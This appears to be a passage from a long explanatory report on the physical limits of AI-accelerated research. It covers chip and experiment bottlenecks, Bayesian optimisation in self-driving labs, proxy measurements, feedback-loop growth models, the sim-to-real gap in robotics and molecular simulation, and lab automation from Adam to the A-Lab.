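AI research also depends on physical hardware, because researchers test their ideas by training models on chips. If thousands of AI agents propose experiments and the number of chips stays the same, the experiments have to wait, as untested ideas do in a chemistry laboratory. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's active experimenters each ran a record number of experiments in August 2026, but the company also had more computing power, so it is hard to say how much AI agents contributed.

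More chips also improve AI directly, by allowing companies to train larger models. Suppose better algorithms account for 40% of AI progress, and more and better chips for the other 60%. If algorithms improved five times as fast, overall progress would be 0.4 × 5 + 0.6, or 2.6, times as fast. To speed up the part that comes from chips, companies would need to design and make chips faster, build data centres and find the electricity to run them.

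Better algorithms can partly make up for a shortage of chips. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of the same kind. But researchers also want to run larger experiments, since a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

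Forethought expects the physical economy to catch up eventually, with robots building the power plants and chip factories that AI needs. But it says that certain technologies might not speed up until robots have started to expand industry, because researchers will lack the physical infrastructure to run their experiments.

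## How long results take and how far waiting can be cut

Some experiments give a result within minutes, while others take years. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that takes about 4.5 minutes to mix food colouring with water and measure how much light the mixture absorbs. Blekhman writes that recruiting the participants for a clinical study alone takes years.

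| Experiment | Time | Main reason for the wait | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing and measuring a dye solution | 4.5 minutes | Speed of the robot | Qin and colleagues |
| Heating salts to make a solid electrolyte | Nearly 6 hours, plus cooling | Chemical reaction, furnace | Chen and colleagues |
| Charging and discharging a small test battery | 6 days | Battery chemistry | Lee and colleagues |
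| Breeding mice with the right genes | Many months | Reproduction and growth | Blekhman |
| Wearing out 123 large battery cells | 1,333 days (estimate) | Ageing of the cells | Zhang and colleagues |
| Recruiting people for a clinical study | Years | Finding suitable participants | Blekhman |

How fast something grows, ages or reacts limits how soon an experiment can produce results, although a laboratory can sometimes speed up a reaction with more heat or a catalyst.

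Equipment causes delays mostly because samples have to queue for it. If ten samples each need a day in the only furnace, the last result arrives on day ten. With ten furnaces, all the results arrive after one day. An eleventh furnace would save no time, because each sample still needs a day of heating.

Institutions add delays during which no experiments are done. Blekhman estimates that a successful grant proposal takes 12 to 18 months from submission to funding. He would like funders to take four weeks, which could let a project start about a year earlier without changing its experiments.

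Many long waits have several causes. In a clinical trial, better organisation could speed up approvals and the search for patients. But a trial that tests whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years needs five years of follow-up, unless doctors can find an earlier sign that it works.

### Running experiments in parallel

Suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest temperature at which a crystal forms, using a furnace with 1,024 settings. The crystal forms at every setting at or above some threshold and at none below it. As in the puzzle about the 1,000 compounds, repeatedly halving the range finds the answer in ten tests, run one after another.

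A chemist with 31 furnaces can finish in two rounds. In the first round, 31 evenly spaced settings divide the range into 32 blocks of 32 settings each, and the results show which block contains the threshold. Another 31 tests inside that block find the exact setting. In general, k tests per round divide the remaining possibilities by k + 1, so r rounds are enough if (k + 1)^r is at least 1,024.

| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests | Time if each test takes six days |
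|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 60 days |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 30 days |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 12 days |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 | 6 days |

With 31 furnaces, the chemist needs a fifth as many rounds but about six times as many tests. The first halving of the time takes only five extra tests, while the last, from 12 days to six, takes 961.

Adding furnaces can't bring the total time below that of a single test. Some experiments also have to run one after another because one supplies what the next needs. A chemist has to make an electrolyte before testing a battery that contains it, and doctors want to see what a drug does to animals before they give it to people.

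A single mistake can also ruin every test in a parallel batch. If the salts are damp, a chemist who runs one test at a time may notice after the first or second, but a chemist who runs 31 furnaces at once will already have spoiled 31 samples.

### Choosing the next experiment

Real searches are usually messier than finding a threshold. A chemist may have to choose a temperature, a pressure and four ingredients at once, and the same recipe can give slightly different results on different days. The most widely used way for an autonomous laboratory to choose its next experiment is Bayesian optimisation, according to Torresi and Friederich (2025), in *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs*. Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, break it down into six steps:

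1. Collect some initial results.
2. Fit a surrogate model, which predicts the result of every experiment nobody has run yet and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Give each possible experiment a score, using a formula called an acquisition function.
4. Pick the experiment with the highest score.
5. Run it.
6. Add the result to the data, update the surrogate model and go back to step 3.

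The laboratory stops when the results no longer improve or are good enough.

The surrogate model is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar results. Its predictions are therefore fairly certain near settings the laboratory has already tried and uncertain far from them.

A common acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which an experiment would beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero. If the model predicts a result μ with standard deviation σ, and the best result so far is b, then

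expected improvement = σ × (Z × Φ(Z) + φ(Z)), where Z = (μ − b) / σ

Here φ(Z) is the height of the standard bell curve at Z, and Φ(Z) is the area under the curve to the left of Z. Suppose a chemist's best yield so far is 70%, and the model offers three candidates:

| Candidate | Predicted yield | Standard deviation | Expected improvement (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 1 | 2.0 |
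| B | 68% | 10 | 3.1 |
| C | 60% | 3 | Less than 0.001 |

The software picks B, even though B's predicted result is worse than the current best. B might do much better than predicted, and a bad result would use up only one experiment. Candidate C's predicted result is poor and fairly certain, so testing it would waste an experiment.

The method can also choose several experiments to run in parallel, but the software must then account for those still running. Otherwise it might fill all 31 furnaces with near copies of candidate B.

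Noise makes the search longer. Wakabayashi and Otsuka point out that the software may reasonably propose repeating an old experiment to check its result. The highest measurement may be high only by chance. In simulations, Torresi and Friederich got better final choices when they used the surrogate model's predictions than when they picked the sample with the best single result.

### How many experiments this saves

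In *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected published measurements of how much such algorithms help. They define the acceleration factor as the number of experiments a comparison method needs to reach a certain result, divided by the number the algorithm needs. If random choice takes 60 experiments and the algorithm takes 10, the factor is 6. The published factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6.

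Most of the studies compared the algorithm with random choice, but chemists don't choose their experiments at random, so a factor of 6 doesn't mean that research goes six times faster. If a chemist needs half as many experiments as random choice does, the algorithm's advantage over the chemist is a factor of 3.

The few comparisons with people had mixed results. In a simulated search for the best synthesis temperature, human experts took 13 or 14 trials and Bayesian optimisation took ten, a factor of only 1.3. But that problem had just one variable, and people find it much harder to keep track of many. Adesiji and colleagues also describe a contest between Bayesian optimisation and 50 expert chemists, with ten variables and data from earlier experiments. The chemists got 15% higher yields in their first five experiments. By the fifteenth experiment the algorithm had overtaken them on average,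 and within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did.

Acceleration factors also depend on how researchers calculate them. One team searched for the toughest design of a small 3D-printed structure and compared Bayesian optimisation with testing 600 designs on a regular grid. The factor was 18 or 56, depending on how good a design both methods had to find. Only seven of the 33 factors Adesiji and colleagues list come from studies they class as experimental. The others come from replaying old data or computer models.

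The gains tend to be larger in searches with more variables. They peak at about 10 to 20 experiments per variable, then shrink because random choice eventually finds good settings too. Adesiji and colleagues note that the order of experiments stops mattering once a laboratory has tried enough of the possibilities.

Bayesian optimisation therefore suits quick experiments. At 10 to 20 experiments per variable, a problem with six variables needs 60 to 120 experiments. A robot can run these one after another in 4.5 to nine hours if each takes 4.5 minutes, but they would take one to two years at six days each. A laboratory with slow experiments therefore has to run them in batches, and it can't use the results of one experiment to choose another in the same batch.

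### A language model as the planner

Qin and colleagues used their dye-mixing robot to compare Bayesian optimisation with an AI agent based on the language model Claude Opus 5. The task was to find the amounts of red, yellow and blue dye and water that would absorb as much light as a target mixture at each of three wavelengths. The instructions to the model didn't mention colour, so it had to treat the task as a purely mathematical problem. It could write and run code. Each method had 48 tests per target.

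| Target | Tests needed by Bayesian optimisation | Tests needed by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 |
| 3 | Not reached in 48 | 11 |

The language model did better than the Bayesian optimiser on all three targets, but each method tried each target only once, so the results could partly be due to luck. The optimiser also had to start with 12 random mixtures, while the language model chose to start with five tests: an equal mixture of all four liquids, then each liquid on its own. The longer start could account for up to seven of the 11 extra tests that the optimiser needed on each of the first two targets, but it hardly explains the optimiser's failure on the third.

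Earlier language models did worse in a different kind of test. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Gupta and colleagues shuffled the experimental results before showing them to AI agents. The agents often still chose the same experiments, so they can't have been learning much from the results. The dye-mixing agent clearly did learn from its results, since it fitted curves to them and changed the type of curve when the fit was poor.

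The optimiser took about 16 seconds to choose each mixture and the language model about 19, while the robot's work took 4.5 minutes. By Amdahl's law, instant decisions would have shortened each cycle by only about 6%. Better decisions saved much more time. On the first target, the language model needed about 48 minutes in total and the optimiser about 100.

But dye mixing is an unusually easy experiment. The liquids are cheap and safe, and the robot never has to deal with sticky powders or failed reactions. The comparison is good evidence that language models can plan simple searches, but much weaker evidence about how well they would search for a new battery material.

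### Cheaper and earlier measurements

Researchers can also save time by using a proxy, a quick or cheap measurement that predicts the result of a slow or expensive one. Hur and Lee propose this for a laboratory that 3D-prints metal parts. Engineers normally measure a metal's strength by pulling a sample until it breaks. A hardness test is much quicker, and within one family of alloys, harder metals are usually stronger. An AI agent would predict strength from hardness and order the slower test only when the prediction was too uncertain. Hur and Lee are still building the laboratory, so there are no results yet.

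Suppose an engineer wants to compare the strength of 100 alloys, and the full test costs $1,000 per alloy while a quick proxy test costs $100. Running the full test on all of them costs $100,000. Running the quick test on all of them and the full test on only the best 20 costs $30,000. If the quick test cost $500, the total would be $70,000. If its results were unrelated to strength, the 20 finalists would be a random selection, with only a one-in-five chance of including the strongest alloy.

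In *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research* (2024), Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues measured savings of this kind in three chemistry and materials tasks. Using a cheap source of information alongside the expensive one cut the cost of the search by up to 56%, 59% and 68%. When they made the cheap source in one task less accurate and raised its cost to half that of the expensive one, the best version of the method saved only 7%, and another version did worse than using the expensive source alone.

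Their rule of thumb is that a proxy should cost less than a tenth as much as the real measurement and have an R² above 0.8, which roughly means it accounts for more than 80% of the variation in the real results. The rule isn't strict, since the proxy in one of the successful tasks cost a sixth as much. It can be hard to apply, because researchers often don't know how accurate a proxy is until they have made several expensive measurements.

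Torresi and Friederich developed an algorithm that decides after each cheap measurement whether to continue with the sample or put it aside, and it can return to that sample later. In three of four tasks, it found molecules in the top 1% at half the cost of ordinary Bayesian optimisation. But they tested it on existing data, and in two of those three tasks even the expensive measurement was a computer calculation. A real sample may also spoil while it waits.

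The most useful proxies for slow experiments are early signs of the final result. *Predicting Battery Lifetime Under Varying Usage Conditions from Early Aging Data* (2023) describes how researchers used early predictions of battery life to speed up the search for a good fast-charging procedure. Zhang and colleagues predict battery life in a similar way, but the error they report is for the average life of each of 37 groups of cells, so predictions for individual cells could be further off.

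Early signs can mislead when two things look alike at first and diverge later. *Predicting the impact of formation protocols on battery lifetime immediately after manufacturing* (2022) compared batteries whose first charging, called formation, was either fast or standard. Both groups lost capacity at nearly the same rate for about 250 cycles. Then all the batteries began to fail quickly, but the fast-formation ones lasted over 100 cycles longer. Comparing capacity after 200 cycles would have shown almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues partly avoid this problem by also estimating physical properties of the cells, such as the amount of active material in the negative electrode.

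A proxy can also fail to measure something important. A hardness test doesn't detect pores deep inside a metal part, as Hur and Lee point out, but those pores can make the part break. Optimisation may make such errors more common. An algorithm that searches for the hardest metal gets no signal about pores that the hardness test can't detect, so it may settle on a printing process that produces many of them.

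Proxies are least reliable in the search for new materials, because these may not follow the patterns in the old data. Canty, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Science acceleration and accessibility with self-driving labs*, therefore want laboratories to keep checking their proxies against new measurements, so some slow experiments have to continue. These can run in the background while researchers work with the proxy, but if the proxy turns out to be wrong, the researchers may have to redo months of work.

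### The time round a feedback loop

Waiting has a further effect when the results of research speed up later research, as when AI helps to build better AI. Economists often model this with the equation

dA/dt = k × A^r

where A is the capability of the AI, t is time and k is a constant. If r is greater than 1, the curve approaches a vertical asymptote, which means that A goes to infinity by a particular date.

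Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that this is harder to achieve than the equation suggests. The equation treats progress as continuous, but developers have to finish an improvement before it can help with the next one. Forethought calls the time taken by each loop of this process the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a limited number of loops can happen before any given date. Each loop adds a finite amount to A, so A can't reach infinity by then, however large the improvements are.

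A vertical asymptote therefore requires the generation time to shrink quickly towards zero. In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AIs working as researchers double the speed of computers in two years. Since the AIs run on those computers, they now work twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings therefore take a total of 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

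If the generation time shrinks more slowly, the asymptote disappears. If successive loops take 1 year, 1/2 of a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, the first thousand take about 7.5 years and the first million about 14.4. The total keeps growing without limit, so infinitely many loops can't happen by any fixed date.

Physical steps make it very unlikely that the time per generation could get close to zero. Suppose that in Solomonoff's example, making the new chips always takes at least a month. The generations then take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and one month each from then on. After four years, computers are 64 times faster, whereas without the one-month minimum they would be infinitely fast. But they still double in speed every month, so a year later they are another 4,096 times faster.

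Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth depends on how much each loop adds. Growth is linear if each loop adds the same amount, and exponential if each adds the same percentage, as in the chip example. If the percentage keeps rising, growth is faster than exponential but still has no vertical asymptote. In practice, growth would probably slow at some point as improvements ran out.

The minimum also varies widely between loops. Forethought estimates that it takes decades to develop a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology, months to improve how companies train their models, and seconds to improve some of the software around a model. The fastest loops would probably run out of improvements soon if nothing else changed, but slower loops could still be dangerous. If AI made AI research just ten times faster, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone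 would make in a decade.

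## How far simulators can replace experiments

Replacing an experiment with a simulation saves labour and waiting time. Researchers mostly use three kinds of simulator. Physics engines calculate how objects move and collide, chemistry and biology programs calculate how molecules and living things behave, and video models predict what a camera would see next.

### Physics engines

A physics engine divides time into steps of a few milliseconds. In each step it adds up the forces on every object, checks which objects are touching, works out how hard they push on each other and moves everything a little. Graphics chips can run thousands of copies of a scene at once. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how engineers have used these parallel simulations to train four-legged robots to walk within minutes.

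Contact is the hardest part to simulate. Solid objects can't overlap, and the friction between them can't exceed a certain fraction of the force pressing them together. Calculating both effects exactly is slow, so physics engines take shortcuts. According to *CLASH* (2026), some let objects sink into each other slightly and then push them apart. Others simplify the friction limit, which should be the same in every direction. *CRISP* (2026) notes that this simplification biases the friction. For example, if an engine applies the limit separately along two axes, a block sliding diagonally can meet 41% more friction than one sliding along an axis.

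Soft objects are even harder to simulate. A physics engine can describe a rigid block by its position and orientation, but cloth, cables, food and living tissue change shape, so the engine has to track many small pieces of each. This makes it harder to train laboratory robots in simulation, because the sticky powders and thick liquids that Coley mentions are even less like rigid blocks.

### Simulating molecules and living things

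Physicists have known the equations that govern molecules for about a century, but solving them exactly is far too slow for all but the smallest. Chemists therefore use approximations, most often density functional theory, which works with the overall density of the electrons instead of tracking every electron. Small errors in energy then become large errors in speed. The rate of a reaction is roughly proportional to

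e^(−E/RT)

where E is the energy barrier that the molecules have to cross and RT is about 0.59 kilocalories per mole at room temperature. If the calculated barrier is 1.4 kilocalories per mole too low, the predicted rate is about ten times too high. If it is 3 too low, the rate is about 160 times too high. Errors of a few kilocalories per mole are common.

Programs that simulate the movements of individual atoms are also poorly suited to long processes, because each step covers only about a millionth of a billionth of a second. The salts in Chen and colleagues' battery project spent five hours at full heat in the furnace, which would take almost 2 × 10^19 steps to simulate. And chemists usually simulate a small, perfect crystal, while the real sample was a pressed powder with many boundaries between grains. This difference may be part of the reason the predicted conductivity was so far off.

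Cells are harder to simulate. Biologists can write equations for a few interacting proteins, but a cell contains thousands of kinds of protein, and nobody has measured most of the rates at which they react. A simulation of a drug acting on one protein also leaves out any other protein the drug binds to.

### Video models that learn to predict a scene

A learned world model is an AI model that predicts how a scene will change, usually as video, based on training recordings instead of hand-written equations. In an example from *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon model directs hands in video generated by another model, Gemini Omni, to arrange five scattered Scrabble tiles into Argon's name. Argon writes an instruction for one movement, inspects the frames Omni generates, and then writes the next instruction.

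Simulating with video models is appealing because nobody has to build the scene by hand, and a model trained on enough videos of cloth being folded might predict how cloth folds without any equations for it. But a video doesn't directly record forces, weights or anything hidden from the camera. *WorldPhy* (2026) scored 13 video models on 300 robot tasks and found physical flaws even in the leading ones, including in videos that showed the robot following its instructions.

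### Measuring the gap

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how something performs in a simulator and in the physical world. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured it in *GAUGE* for simple events such as a ball bouncing or a block sliding down a slope. They recorded each event 20 times with 16 infrared cameras, then recreated 14 of the events in the physics engines Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton. They entered the measured weights, friction and stiffness, and left the other settings at their defaults.

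In the table, an error of 1 means the simulation differed from the average real motion as much as a typical repeat of the real event did.

| Event | Error of the best engine | Error of the worst engine |
|---|---|---|
| Metal block on a turntable | 0.17 | 20.0 |
| Metal block sliding down a slope | 0.58 | 1.95 |
| Stretching satin | 0.73 | 1.51 |
| Flinging satin | 8.5 | 128 |
| Shearing soft foam | 15.3 | 26.6 |
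| Bouncing a rubber ball | 15.6 | 22.7 |

The engines simulated sliding and slow stretching well, but did badly with impacts, fast cloth and foam. No engine was best on every test. Isaac Sim, for example, had the smallest error on the turntable and the largest on the flung satin. Some of the ratios look worse than they are, because even a small error looks large when the real event hardly varies, and because an engineer would normally tune the settings. But tuning would have to correct large errors in Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a row of hanging balls transfers momentum from one end to the other. Two of the engines transferred only about a fifth and a quarter as much momentum as the real balls, and the third produced no usable simulation.

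Video models did much worse. Wang and colleagues gave six of them a still image and a description of what should happen. In the best model's videos, a falling ball accelerated at only 1.84 metres per second squared instead of 9.81. Some pendulum swings followed the right kind of curve almost perfectly but took 1.9 seconds instead of 1.06.

Slow motion alone can't explain the errors in the videos. In the closest video, made by a model called Wan 2.7, each swing took 1.73 times as long as it should have. Apparent acceleration shrinks with the square of the slowdown, so a ball slowed by the same factor should appear to accelerate at about 3.3 metres per second squared. The ball in the same model's video accelerated at 0.16 metres per second squared.

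For a robot, exact motion may matter less than whether it completes the task. *X2Real* (2026), a report from the company X Square Robot, built simulated copies of eight real tabletop tasks and tested a robot model trained only on real data. On the five easier tasks, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.96. Adding the three tasks that require precision lowered it to 0.74. That corresponds to an R² of about 0.55, well short of the 0.8 that Sabanza-Gil and colleagues recommend for a proxy.

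The biggest difference was in putting a pair of glasses on a shelf, which the robot did successfully 70% of the time in reality and never in simulation. In the simulator, a failed attempt could fold the legs of the glasses, leaving the robot in a situation its training hadn't covered. The robot's behavior could also differ when it succeeded in both settings. For example, the real robot picked up a spoon on its first try, while the simulated one needed about ten tries.

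These correlations also compare tasks, not robot models. A simulator could correctly predict that glasses are harder to handle than spoons and still rank the worse of two robot models higher. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends checking whether a simulator ranks robot models correctly. In *RoboDojo* (2026), several models ranked differently in simulation than in real tests, although the tasks weren't exactly the same.

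### A can that flew out of its basket

Ordinary software bugs cause some of the gap. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines a simulated test in which a robot puts a can into a basket. In one run, the robot placed the can correctly and let go. The can's speed then jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in a single 4-millisecond step, and it flew out of the basket, which the test counted as the robot's failure.

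The cause was a fixed threshold in PhysX, the physics engine behind the test. When the basket's thin wall was made of small enough pieces, PhysX could calculate that the can overlapped the wall by about two centimetres even though they weren't touching. It then removed the false overlap in one step, which launched the can.

One robot model failed 44 times on five tasks of this type, and 40 of those failed runs contained such an event. Its official score was 83.1%, but the true figure could be from 75.8% to 98.5%, depending on how the affected runs would have ended without the event. With a smaller threshold, the model succeeded in 98 of 100 new runs, compared with 89 before.

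### When video models are too optimistic

Video models, by contrast, tend to overestimate how often robots succeed. The main concern in *ProWorld* (2026) is that a model will show a robot lifting an object it missed, so the researchers added failed grasps to the training data. The resulting predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with real success rates across three robot models and four tasks. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) also found that other video models often overestimated success, and that its own model was still too optimistic about failures involving contact.

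*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also finds slightly inflated scores, but argues that they don't matter much if the better robot still scores higher. That is right if the simulator raises every score by about the same amount, but not if it favours robots that often narrowly miss, because the error then affects how the robots rank.

### Why the winner disappoints

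Suppose a chemist simulates 1,000 candidate molecules whose true quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The simulator's score is the true quality plus a random error with the same average and standard deviation. The scores are right on average across all the molecules, but the highest score is about twice that molecule's true quality.

Each score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both with a standard deviation of 1, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) = 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of the winner's score, and the winner's true quality averages only about 2.3.

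| Candidates | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

A bigger search still finds a better molecule, but that molecule's score is also more exaggerated. This is probably one reason why, as Coley observes, the top-scoring molecules often disappoint.

Even a bad simulator can be useful in the same example. If the chemist makes the ten highest-scoring molecules and measures them accurately, the best of the ten has a true quality of about 3.0 on average, compared with 3.24 from testing all 1,000. The simulator replaces 990 experiments with very little loss of quality, even though half the variation in its scores is error.

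That result depends on the errors being independent. If the simulator overrates a whole family of similar molecules, all ten finalists may come from that family and fail together.

Robot training makes this more likely, because the training program tries a huge number of movements and keeps those that score well. In Zhou and colleagues' test with a can, 16 of one model's successful runs also contained a false launch, and after such a launch the can sometimes lands back in the basket. A program that rewards success would reinforce the movements that led to such a landing. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) notes that even small differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to turn higher simulated scores into better real performance.

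### Varying the simulator's settings

One remedy, called domain randomisation, is to train a robot in many slightly different simulated worlds. Suppose a robot learns to push a one-kilogram block in a simulator where the friction coefficient is 0.4. A push of 4 newtons is just enough to move the block. If the real coefficient is 0.6, the same push will fail, because the block needs almost 6 newtons. But if the coefficient varies from 0.2 to 0.8 during training, the robot has to learn something more general, such as pushing harder until the block slides.

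The method works only if reality resembles some of the variations. If the real block stands on a cloth that bunches up in front of it, no friction coefficient will reproduce that. Very wide variation can also make a robot slow and cautious, since it has to cope with everything.

### Fitting the simulator to real data

Engineers can also measure the real system and adjust the simulator until it matches. *X2Real* recorded a person operating real robot arms by remote control, replayed the same commands in simulation, and used a search algorithm to adjust how strongly each simulated joint pulls towards its target and how strongly it resists fast movement. The simulated arms ended up within millimetres of the real ones.

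The robot still failed with the glasses. Moving an arm through empty air gives no information about how glasses slip, bend or fold. *X2Real* acknowledges that the best settings for matching movements may not be the best for handling objects.

For soft objects, researchers can build the simulated scene from recordings of the real one. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) did this for packing toys, routing a rope and pushing a block. In one toy-packing experiment, the robot's success rate peaked after 5,000 rounds of training and fell sharply by 7,000, both in simulation and in reality. An engineer could have used the simulation to decide when to stop training, though some of the simulated success rates were wrong.

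Researchers can correct a simulator's results even when they can't fix the simulator. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines many simulated tests with a few run both in simulation and in reality. In the simplest version, a robot might succeed in 80% of 1,000 simulated tests. On 50 tasks tested both ways, it succeeds in 82% of the simulated runs and 70% of the real ones. The simulator's success rate was 12 points too high on those tasks, so the corrected estimate is 80 − 12 = 68%. If the simulator's errors vary a lot from task to task, 50 pairs won't be enough to estimate the correction precisely, and the engineer needs more real tests.

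### Trusting the simulator less where it is unsure

The chemist with 1,000 molecules could also discount each score according to how uncertain it is. If the true qualities have standard deviation 1 and average 0, and the error in a particular score has standard deviation s, the best estimate is

score / (1 + s²)

A molecule with a score of 4 and s = 2 has an estimated quality of 4/5 = 0.8. One with a score of 3 and s = 0.5 has an estimated quality of 3/1.25 = 2.4, so it is the better choice despite its lower score.

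This requires a good estimate of s. A common method is to run several simulators and measure how much they disagree, but they may share a flaw. In all four of Wang and colleagues' foam tests, the errors of Isaac Sim and Newton were within 5% of each other in size, and each error was at least ten times the normal variation between real trials. Learned models can also assign high confidence to wrong predictions about situations unlike their training data.

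Researchers have tried discarding video models' predictions that look physically odd. In *Reference-Free Assessment of Physical Consistency in World Model-based Video Generation* (2026), robots succeeded in 74.6% of the generated videos with few oddities, close to the 79.0% success rate measured on real robots. But the rate was 70.2% for videos with many oddities and only 66.2% for a random selection, which one would expect to fall between the other two groups. This weakens the evidence that discarding odd videos makes the predicted success rate more accurate.

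### Wings and medicines

Aircraft design is probably the clearest case of simulation replacing experiments. Boeing built and tested about 77 wings in wind tunnels for the 767, which first flew in 1981, but only 11 for the 787, which first flew in 2009. Growing experience may explain some of the drop, but much of it came from computer simulations of airflow. Engineers have had the equations for flowing air since the nineteenth century and can compare their simulations with decades of wind-tunnel measurements. The simulations are still inaccurate when air separates from the wing, as it does near a stall, and pilots still test each new type of aircraft in flight before it carries airline passengers.

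Simulators are a poor substitute for clinical trials in drug development. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter trials never reach the market, despite promising results in computer, cell and animal studies. Nobody has equations that describe a whole patient, and a trial that could show where a simulation went wrong takes years.

AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has replaced some experiments in biology. It predicts a protein's shape, often accurately enough that biologists don't need to spend months measuring it. But it was trained on about 170,000 structures that biologists had already measured, and doctors can't tell from a protein's shape alone whether blocking the protein will help a patient.

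### Gemini 4 Argon and digital copies of real scenes

General AI models can now do much of the work of building a simulated scene, which used to take an engineer a lot of time. Rao describes a four-legged Spot robot with an arm that had to throw drink cans into a bin with a foot pedal. Argon built a working digital copy of the bin in a physics engine and practised balancing on three legs there before the real robot stepped on the pedal. Rao says Argon can build such copies from a robot's camera, video filmed by a person wearing a camera, or a sketch on paper.

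Google DeepMind also used Argon in developing its newest robot model, which Parada (2026) announced on 10 November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. The Chinese journalist 易 (2026) describes the process in *刚被判“死刑”的具身模型，被谷歌救了？*. Researchers supply camera footage of a real scene, and Argon helps build a digital copy and generates thousands of practice runs under different conditions. When a robot fails, Argon analyses the video, suggests possible causes and helps the researchers test a fix, either in simulation or on the real robot.

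Finding out why a robot failed may be as valuable as the practice runs, because fewer real attempts then go into fixes that could not work. But the researchers still needed real-world data and demonstrations of the tasks, according to 易. A camera can show a pedal's shape, but someone or something has to press the pedal to find out how stiff its spring is. In the bin task, the instructions required Argon to check the real cameras before the robot stepped down and again before it let go of a can.

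The new robot model's success rates rose a lot, but they measure the whole system's performance, so they don't show how much the digital copies contributed.

### Will better AI write better simulators?

The work with Argon suggests that AI will improve simulators, so even if they are now too crude to replace many experiments, they may not stay that way. The usual objection is that only an experiment can show whether a simulator is right.

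The objection is partly wrong. Engineers distinguish between verification, which checks whether a program solves its equations correctly, and validation, which checks whether the equations describe the real world. Verification needs no experiments. Zhou and colleagues found the bug in PhysX without a real can, by calculating that the can and the wall were typically 15 millimetres apart. All three of Wang and colleagues' engines slightly changed the total energy of a frictionless pendulum, which should stay constant. An AI that is good at programming could find and fix many such errors quickly.

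Chemists can check a fast approximation against a slower, more exact calculation, so AI could improve much of computational chemistry without waiting for laboratory results. It would help less in biology, where the main problem is that nobody knows which equations to solve.

Validating a simulator requires experiments, though perhaps not very many, and others can reuse one laboratory's measurements. For example, developers can test any future physics engine against Wang and colleagues' collection of about 1,560 recordings. As a statistical rule of thumb, if a simulator's predictions hold up in all of n independent tests, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than 1% of the time therefore takes about 300 tests with no failures. A more capable AI would need just as many tests unless it had some other reason to trust the simulator.

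With enough equipment, a battery laboratory could run 300 six-day tests at the same time and finish within a week. But 300 five-year drug trials would take at least five years, even if they all ran at the same time.

The tests also have to resemble the cases in which people will use the simulator. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar robot controllers may predict poorly for one that behaves in new ways. New materials and drugs raise the same problem for simulators as for proxies. A chemist who finds a promising material of an unfamiliar kind still has to make and test it, even if the simulator predicted the properties of familiar kinds well.

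## How much laboratory work still needs people

Biologists and chemists have been automating experiments for about twenty years, and some laboratories now run unattended overnight. But people still set up the experiments, refill the robots, fix them when they fail, and check the results. The more of this people have to do, the less the robots can ease the shortage of physical labor.

### From Adam to the A-Lab

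In 2009, King's team at Aberystwyth University in Wales presented Adam, a robot scientist it had built. Adam studied baker's yeast, which has some enzymes that biologists couldn't match to a gene. Adam's software guessed which genes were responsible, and its robots then grew strains of yeast that lacked those genes to see what changed. Technicians only had to bring supplies and take away waste, but King's team confirmed the conclusions by hand.

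Adam's successor, Eve, looked for drugs against malaria and other tropical diseases. Ordinary drug screening tests every compound in a collection. Eve tested some of them, used the results to predict which of the others might work, and tested those next. It found, for example, that triclosan, an antibacterial ingredient in some toothpastes, blocks an enzyme that malaria parasites need.

Adam and Eve mostly moved liquids, which machines handle well. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California works with powders, like the salts that the chemists in the Microsoft battery project ground by hand. Its robots mix the powders, heat them in furnaces and X-ray the products. Software identifies the products from their X-ray patterns and chooses another recipe if one fails. In 2023 the materials scientist Gerbrand Ceder and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that in 17 days the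 A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds, which they described as new.

### What the A-Lab had really made

The chemists Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues examined each claimed success and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials.

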